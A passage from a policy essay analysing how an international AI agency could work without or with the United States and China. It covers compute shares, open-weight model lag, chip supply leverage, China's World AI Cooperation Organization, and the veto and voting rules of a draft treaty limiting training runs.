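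Any group of states can also write standards, for instance on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Developers currently set their own risk thresholds, and nobody outside the companies verifies them in a standard way. The difficulty is getting American and Chinese companies to comply. Governments that control access to a large market can do this without help from Washington or Beijing by making compliance a condition of sale. The European Union, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents, wherever they are based.

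Without the United States or China, though, an agency's standards would probably have rivals. In July 2026 a Chinese institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. A few weeks earlier the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. If these efforts produce conflicting standards, developers may be able to choose the least strict.

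### How much compute an agency could inspect

Inspectors need a state's permission to enter its territory, so an agency could inspect only the developers and data centres in its member states. According to the UN panel, 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15 per cent is in China and 10 per cent is elsewhere. The panel also counts 59 notable AI models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 by institutions in China and 13 by institutions elsewhere.

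The table shows the most that an agency could reach with different members:

| Members | Share of computing power | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every country | 100% | 107 (100%) |
| Every country except China | 85% | 72 (67%) |
| Every country except the United States | 25% | 48 (45%) |
| Every country except both | 10% | 13 (12%) |
| Only the United States and China | 90% | 94 (88%) |

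Without China, inspectors would keep access to most of the compute but lose about a third of the notable models. Without the United States, they would lose three-quarters of the compute and more than half the models. An agency with only the United States and China as members could cover more than one with every other country, which supports Scher and colleagues' decision to build their draft treaty around them.

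The percentages for compute are less precise than they look. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses data collected up to March 2025. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, although the UN panel's summary calls the machines in it the world's "top 500 AI supercomputers". It includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single system could noticeably change the distribution, but they consider the national shares reliable because they checked them against other data.

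The size of the American lead also depends on how one measures performance. The shares of 75 and 15 per cent come from adding up each system's theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a precision that developers often use for training. By that measure, American systems had about five times the capacity of Chinese ones. The researchers also calculated how many Nvidia H100 chips would match each system at lower precision, where newer chips gain speed. On that count, the United States had the equivalent of 850,000 chips and China 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

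The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, estimates that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the world would have about eight times as much in December 2026 as in March 2025, when Pilz and colleagues stopped counting. Most of today's chips would have been installed since then, so national shares could have shifted considerably.

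Location is the right measure for inspectors who have to enter a building, but it does not show who owns or uses the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States, so an agency without American membership could inspect American-owned data centres in countries such as Ireland or Japan. The owners could respond by moving sensitive projects to data centres in the United States.

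### How soon an outsider could undo a limit

A limit on training needs the widest membership of all, because it fails if someone outside can do what the members have given up. Even an agreement between the United States and China would leave a gap. The European Union's systems in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues had a combined theoretical speed of 5.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Large training runs typically achieve about 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds, so together these systems could have performed:

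5.6 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ calculations

That is about 19 times the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. Owners probably wouldn't devote every system to the same training run, but the dataset also leaves out most of the world's capacity. A treaty between the United States and China might hold for a while without other countries, but it would eventually need them.

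The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how quickly an outsider could catch up with a limit. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on 3 December 2026 by matching each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on an index of benchmarks. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

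These figures grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. For four other major releases since 2024, it was between 71 and 175 days.

Suppose the United States joined an agency and froze its models at their level of 3 December, while China stayed out. If Chinese developers stayed the same distance behind, anyone could download a model as capable as the frozen ones within about two to six months. After that, the limit would mostly hold back the companies that obeyed it. If China joined and the United States stayed out, there would be no delay, because the leading closed models are American and their developers could continue.

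The estimate that open models lag by two to six months may be too low. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

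Followers might also slow down once the leaders stopped. The UN panel notes that developers increasingly need access to the most capable models to build the next generation. A Chinese company that learns from American models would lose that help if those models stopped improving. Raschka measured the lag while the leaders were still advancing, so the measurement cannot show how fast the others would progress after the leaders stopped.

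An agency could do even less about models that are already public. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, whether or not the United States and China join the agency.

### Reaching non-members through chips and markets

American companies sold oil to Italy while the League tried to isolate it, and an AI agency could face a similar outside market in compute. A developer forbidden to run a large training job in a member state could rent chips in a non-member's data centre over the internet, without anything being shipped across a border. Members could ban their own companies from doing this, but would struggle to detect it without the cloud provider's cooperation. If the United States were the non-member, the outside market would be three times the size of the members' market.

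An agency could put pressure on outsiders through the supply of chips, which is much more concentrated than the supply of oil was. According to the UN panel, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps of production. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced chips, including almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the leading AI chips. If the governments with power over these companies belonged to the agency, it could make inspection a condition of supply.

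A country that lost access to these suppliers could not easily replace them. Italy could turn to American oil within months, but building an advanced chip industry takes far longer. Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, has had years of state support and a strong reason to catch up. Yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

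Existing chips would keep working, though. If China's stock stayed the same for a year while everyone else's grew 3.3-fold, its share of the world's compute would fall from 15 to about 5 per cent. That drop would matter a great deal in a race but much less for a limit on training, because China could still exceed a fixed limit with the chips it already had.

Export controls also fail to stop some smuggling. Epoch AI found that trade data were consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. An agency would have trouble finding smuggled chips in a country that did not admit its inspectors, so it could not be sure how much compute a non-member had.

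This pressure would work far better against China than against the United States. American export controls already restrict what China can buy, and other suppliers are drawing closer to Washington. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. An agency without the United States would have to persuade the Dutch and Taiwanese authorities to cut off some of their companies' most important customers. Taiwan relies on American military support, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so both would have strong reasons to refuse.

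Access to markets would be a better way to influence American companies. An agency's members could agree to admit only models that had passed its tests, and a company with customers in those countries would have good reason to submit its models for testing. But a company can withhold a product from a strict market, as American technology companies have sometimes done in Europe. It can also train a powerful model and use it only internally, which leaves no sale to regulate. Even the European Union has been cautious about using its market power, and in 2026 it postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months.

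Members could also put pressure on companies' foreign operations. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could require it to admit inspectors there and answer questions about its safety work. Countries could attach similar conditions to permits for data centres, though they would risk losing the investment to a less demanding neighbour. Inspectors would learn something about what the companies were doing elsewhere, but they could not check the companies' answers against computers in the United States.

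An agency that included the United States and its partners could slow a Chinese rival but not inspect it. An agency that included China but not the United States could influence the products that American companies sell abroad, but it would have little control over the models they train at home.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has already founded an intergovernmental AI organisation without the United States. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. By November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to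 Cao and Sun's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

The agreement gives the organisation the broad aims of promoting international cooperation and global governance and ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's summary doesn't mention any power to inspect developers or limit training, or any voting rules. In November the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described a more specific programme of practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. He also spoke of getting the organisation up and running, so it was still at an early stage.

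Capacity building means helping countries use AI and influence how it develops. It can include training specialists, adapting models to local languages and providing access to compute. Many governments want this more than safety rules. Before a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, most of them developing, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

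American absence matters less for this work because each country's contribution is useful without the others. If China trains a hundred engineers in Tanzania, they keep their skills whatever the United States does. A safety limit is different because one capable outsider can defeat its purpose, even if every member observes it carefully.

Open-weight models are three months behind the best models. That is a short time for a safety limit to last, but it also means that a health ministry that wants a chatbot in Swahili loses little by using an open-weight model. Members can download Chinese models without asking Washington. They can keep sensitive data in their own countries, and the developer cannot later withdraw the model. An agency without either great power could therefore help its members use models that are already public, although they would have only about a tenth of the world's compute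 to share.

A lack of American hardware would still hurt members. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and Huawei's share is small. The American government could restrict sales to countries that worked closely with China, and China has too few advanced chips to replace all the American ones. Safety matters for these countries too, since models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data.

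So far, countries can accept help from both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the agreement on the Chinese-led organisation three weeks later. A country that wants chips from one group and training from the other gains from belonging to both. Rival bodies that provide benefits to members can therefore coexist more easily than rival bodies that set conflicting limits on the same companies.

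If the World AI Cooperation Organization tried to limit training, Pilz and colleagues' figures suggest it could reach at most 25 per cent of the compute, even if every country except the United States joined. China would bring 15 per cent. The organisation's current membership is also little evidence of how countries would respond to a stricter body. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and ratified the agreement first, but has not had to decide whether to accept foreign inspectors or an order to stop a Chinese company's training run.

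## Whether a veto would bring the United States and China into an AI agency

A veto protects a government from being outvoted. It does much less to persuade a government to join if that government doesn't want any international authority over AI, or doubts that there is a danger to prevent. American and Chinese statements include all three objections.

### What Trump rejected at the United Nations

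President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had called for more oversight less than an hour earlier. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that the United States would watch AI through its own Department of Justice, but that Trump would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

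The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that Trump also repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax and said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". In the same speech he accused the United Nations of imposing the agenda of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected". He urged countries to leave the International Criminal Court because he does not want it to try American soldiers.

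A veto would answer only some of these objections. If an agency had to vote on each new rule, the United States could block any rule that would slow American companies, and it could overrule the agency's officials. But a president who thinks the danger is a hoax would see nothing to gain from an agency that exists to prevent it, even if a veto protected him from its decisions. Trump's complaint about the court also suggests that he objects to any outside jurisdiction over Americans.

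Some of the most powerful people in the American AI industry disagree with him. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, were due to brief the UN Security Council the next day. On 12 September Amodei had asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access, a call that Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported. A later president who shared their concern would see more value in an agency, and might then care a great deal about its voting rules.

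### The dialogue with China

Trump has been more willing to discuss AI with China directly. He and President Xi Jinping talked about regulating it at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned follow-up as the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump's administration. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and thought the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

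The two leaders met again in September, three days after Trump's speech at the United Nations. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

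Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on American television that they had agreed at the summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work.

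None of these arrangements needs a voting rule, because none creates a body that can decide anything. They show that Trump will accept consultation with China, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting inspectors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, thinks such contacts could lead to something stronger. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty describes how the two governments could first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior officials. Later they would warn each other of major training runs, test ways of verifying limits and negotiate a binding agreement. The incident channel resembles the second step.

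### What China has asked for

China's official statements are more favourable to international governance than Trump's. The Global AI Governance Initiative, published by Beijing in October 2023, supports discussing an international institution for AI within the United Nations. It says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. China has since founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai.

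These statements commit China to very little. They leave open whether the institution could inspect a Chinese data centre or stop a Chinese company's training run. In its account of the Shenzhen talks, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China was similarly general, calling for keeping AI "always under human control". When the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures in September, neither China nor the United States supported them, according to Roytburg.

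The American and Chinese objections differ in how far a veto would meet them:

| Objection | Who makes it | Would a veto answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules would hold back national companies | United States | Only for rules that the agency adopts by vote |
| The danger is a hoax | United States | No |
| Unelected officials should not have power over a country | United States | Partly, since the country could overrule them |
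| A few states should not limit others' right to develop AI | China | Yes, for limits the agency might impose on China later |
| Other states should not withhold AI technology | China | Only if the agency controlled the supply of chips |

In theory, China has more reason than the United States to want a veto. It accepts the idea of an international institution but worries about who would control it. A veto would stop an American-led majority from using the agency to hold China back. But a veto would not lift the export controls that Washington already imposes on its own, so China might also ask for access to chips.

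According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators expect Washington to tighten its chip controls and believe this will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, an agency that offered chips in return for inspections would become less attractive to China each year.

### Two-thirds of the Senate

An American president can set up a dialogue or an incident channel without the Senate's consent, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The Senate has sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. In 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and opens members' chemical plants to inspectors, by 74 votes to 26.

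The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be harder to pass. It would require the US government to gather nearly all large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities within 120 days. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could seize private chips under its constitutional power to take property for public use, if it paid compensation. The treaty would also require laws to punish researchers for working on forbidden topics. Both houses of Congress would have to approve these laws and the funding.

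Senators would also notice that, under the draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the members of the Executive Council agree to it. The American member would answer to the president, who could therefore accept new obligations jointly with China without returning to the Senate. Lodge and Borah worried about the same thing with the president's delegate to the League. The Senate would probably insist on approving amendments itself, as it did when the United States joined the IAEA.

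The withdrawal terms are another likely difficulty. As Lodge wanted, a member decides for itself whether extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and may withdraw if they have. But it must give a year's notice and, before leaving, either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. After it left, other states could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms would do little to reassure a senator who valued an easy exit, even if the United States had a veto.

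### The vetoes in the draft treaty

Few designers of AI agencies base their arguments on the League. Van der Merwe and Hadshar come closest when they mistakenly explain why Congress rejected it. Scher and colleagues simply give vetoes to the United States and China, the two countries their treaty cannot do without.

Those vetoes cover the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and proposes changes to the technical limits. They also cover the appointment of the Director-General, who heads the body for a four-year term. One government could therefore leave the post empty by vetoing every candidate.

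The Director-General has one power that these vetoes only partly restrict. If waiting would be dangerous, he or she can immediately change some limits, including the amount of computation allowed in training and the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor. The change lapses after thirty days unless both Council members, the United States and China, approve it.

The treaty's main obligations apply without a vote. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and further training of existing models beyond 10²³. The first limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. These limits would immediately halt much of American companies' work, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead. An American veto would not loosen the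 limits, just as a veto in the League would not have removed Article 10.

A veto would not protect a member from force either. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, any party to the treaty may take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, without a prior vote. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a Council member with a veto could block a finding against itself, as China could in theory do after disabling an American data centre.

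Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves this way whatever a treaty allowed, and that explicit rules might prevent abuse. That may be true, but governments can know such attacks are possible without endorsing them in advance. This provision could be a worse problem for the Senate than the League's automatic embargo.

### What happens when the two governments disagree

The effect of each veto depends on what happens without a decision. If a company may train a model unless the agency stops it, a veto lets the training go ahead, but if the company needs approval first, a veto prevents the training. The draft treaty includes both arrangements, and a single training run can move from one to the other.

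Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ calculations. The treaty's two main thresholds are 10²², above which a run needs approval, and 10²⁴, above which it is banned. This run falls between them, so the company must report its code and data, and inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing. If the American inspector refuses, the default is that the training does not start, so Washington has used a veto to block development.

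Now suppose that both inspectors approve. Halfway through, monitoring reveals a worrying ability, and the Coalition Technical Body orders a pause. China can veto any of the body's decisions, including this one. If it vetoes the pause, the run continues because it is already lawful. The veto then blocks restraint, even though the company, model and thresholds are the same as before.

An emergency rule can restrict smaller runs for only thirty days unless the United States agrees to extend it. Companies may carry out a run of 5 × 10²¹ calculations without telling anyone. If the technical body finds that better methods have made runs of this size dangerous, the Director-General could lower the approval threshold from 10²² to 10²¹. For thirty days, nobody could start such a run without approval. If the United States then refused to extend the change, the old threshold would return and an American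 laboratory could go ahead.

It would not need a monitored facility. The treaty allows clusters equivalent to up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside such facilities, and each H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the run would take:

5 × 10²¹ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 790,000 seconds, or about nine days

The emergency rule would have delayed a nine-day job by a month. That could be enough time to persuade Washington of the danger, but the delay would not stop a government determined to proceed.

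The main matters on which the United States and China might disagree have these defaults:

| Proposed step | Whose agreement it needs | Outcome if one of the two refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A training run below 10²² calculations | Nobody's | The run goes ahead |
| A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
| Raising the 10²⁴ limit | Both, since either can veto it | The ban stays |
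| Lowering a limit permanently | Both | The old limit returns after any emergency period |
| Pausing an approved run | The technical body's, unless either country vetoes it | The run continues |
| A short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Both | No inspection |
| Amending the treaty | Both | The text stays as it is |

A deadlock over the 10²⁴ limit leaves a strict ban in force, much as Persia's lone vote in 1923 kept Article 10 intact. This default is more protective than the UN Security Council's, where a deadlock usually means that nothing happens. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage, since neither government could relax the limits alone under pressure from its companies.

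But starting with a ban also makes the treaty harder to join, because the stronger the initial restrictions, the less a veto can do to make membership attractive. A government that feared being held back could use its veto to protect its freedom if the agency had to adopt every restriction by vote. Under a treaty that starts with a ban, it would give up that freedom on the first day and then need a rival's permission to recover it. The United States and China would each have to trust the other to agree one day to lift the limits.

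### Votes in proportion to investment

Weighted votes could satisfy Washington without giving every major power a veto. Forethought has sketched such a plan, which it calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed organisation would not just regulate AGI but build it, ideally with a monopoly. Its members would vote according to their shares:

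| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other founding members | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries that respect the organisation's rules | 10% |
| For sale to later members and companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need a majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, so the United States could block any of them and would need only a little support to pass one. The other founders would be America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and countries essential to the chip supply chain, apart from Taiwan. Together with the United States, they would hold 67 per cent of the votes, just above two-thirds.

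China could join later and buy shares. Even if it bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, it would have about 24 per cent of the votes, including its part of the reserved shares. Blocking a major decision takes more than a third, and all the countries outside the founding group would fall just short of that even if they voted together. China would have a seat and a share of the benefits, but its vote would matter only when some of America's closest partners voted differently from the United States.

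The plan could give the United States even more control than it appears to. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the entire 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States, with its 52 per cent, would hold 67.5 per cent of those votes. It could then take major decisions alone as well, unless the treaty required two-thirds of all shares rather than two-thirds of voting shares.

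The plan therefore addresses American objections better than Chinese ones. Nobody could outvote Washington, although it would still have to place half of the organisation's computing power in other founders' territory. To bring China in, Forethought relies less on protecting it than on the trade it would lose by staying out, since the plan would exclude countries that broke its rules from all AI-related trade. Beijing has already objected to exclusive groups and technological coercion, and the plan would involve both. OpenAI's 2026 proposals raise a similar difficulty because they describe a US-led body that includes China.

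Forethought's author presents the plan as tentative and has since become more hesitant about it. He also considered a project led by the United Nations, which would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but would involve more concessions to authoritarian countries and be more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. He concludes from the history of the United Nations that it is better to risk a great power's absence than to accept its veto, which is roughly the opposite of the lesson others draw from the League.

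### Building the default into chips

Governments could also build the default into hardware. Researchers have proposed putting secure devices, called hardware-enabled guarantees, inside AI chips to check each job against agreed rules and block any that broke them. Governments would change the rules by signing an update with cryptographic keys. A chip would reject any update that lacked a required signature, so each government with a key would in effect have a veto.

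Such a system needs a fallback rule for when the governments stop agreeing. The simplest is for the chips to keep applying the last rules everyone signed. A veto then preserves whatever is in force, whether strict or lax. Alternatively, the rules could expire after, say, a year. If the chips then allowed everything, a government could escape the limits just by withholding its signature and waiting. If they instead blocked all large training jobs, a government that withheld its signature would stop development in every country, including its own.

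The last version would give both governments a strong reason to keep negotiating. It would also let either of them halt the other's industry during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan or tariffs. A milder fallback might let the chips run existing models but not train new ones, so hospitals and businesses would keep the services they rely on.

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either government permanently shut down the other's. This is the reverse of a veto, because either government could impose restraint without the other's agreement. Forethought proposes a less threatening arrangement, in which each founding member would own some of the chips and, if it thought the others were breaking the rules, could destroy only its own.

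### The case against the vetoes

The most common objection to vetoes is that they cause paralysis. Under the draft treaty, paralysis would at first leave strict limits in place, but those limits would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²² calculations could achieve what takes 8.1 × 10²³ today. Companies could then train, without approval, models that would once have required a run close to the size the treaty bans outright. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but if they failed, the agency would have to lower its thresholds repeatedly, and either government could veto each reduction.

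A possible remedy is to write the reductions into the treaty. The thresholds could fall by two-thirds every year unless both governments agreed to keep them unchanged. Either government could then use its veto to protect the tighter limit, but this would again make the treaty less appealing to a government that wanted room to develop AI.

Critics can also object that the agency could not act against the countries where the leading developers work. A short-notice inspection needs the Council's consensus, so Washington could block an inspection of OpenAI and Beijing one of DeepSeek. The proposal by Scher and colleagues partly answers this objection. Inspectors would already be present wherever there were large numbers of chips, the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, and each government would keep using its own satellites and spies. Refusing an inspection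 would also make the other side suspicious. But these measures would work best for facilities that both sides knew about, and short-notice inspections matter most for sites that one side has hidden.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better. Scher and colleagues borrowed their short-notice inspections from it but reversed its default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accused state nor its accuser votes. The United States and China both joined in 1997 without a veto over inspections of their own territory, although the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. No member requested a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how a great power would respond to one.

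On a Council of two, an abstention rule would let the accuser decide alone, because the accused state could not vote. The treaty could instead give each country a fixed number of inspections that the other had to accept. The draft already caps inspections in any country at 20 a year. Making those inspections a right would remove the veto where it does the most harm, while still limiting how far either side could use them to harass the other or collect its secrets.

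The remaining objection is that two governments would rule everyone else. Under the draft, other countries would accept the same limits on training, chips and research but would have no vote on changing them. The Council could invite them to its discussions and would have to consider the amendments they recommended, but it could reject them all. Many governments would resent this, and it is hard to reconcile with China's insistence on equal rights.

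In reply, Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can respond faster, and that other countries would gain security and access to AI for permitted uses. Only Council members would fund the regular budget. They also expect American and Chinese influence, backed by sanctions if necessary, to bring in nearly every other state. Such pressure could plausibly work on countries that depend on imported chips, but is less likely to work on a nuclear power such as Russia.

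The draft allows the Council to expand and names states with "specific leverage over AI development" as possible members. If each new member received the same powers, every addition would make consensus harder. The Netherlands could claim a seat because ASML is based there. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would have an even stronger claim, but Beijing would never accept it as a member. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could promise to follow the treaty without joining, as it already does with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Taiwan would then have no veto, even though the agency could hardly control the chip supply without its help.
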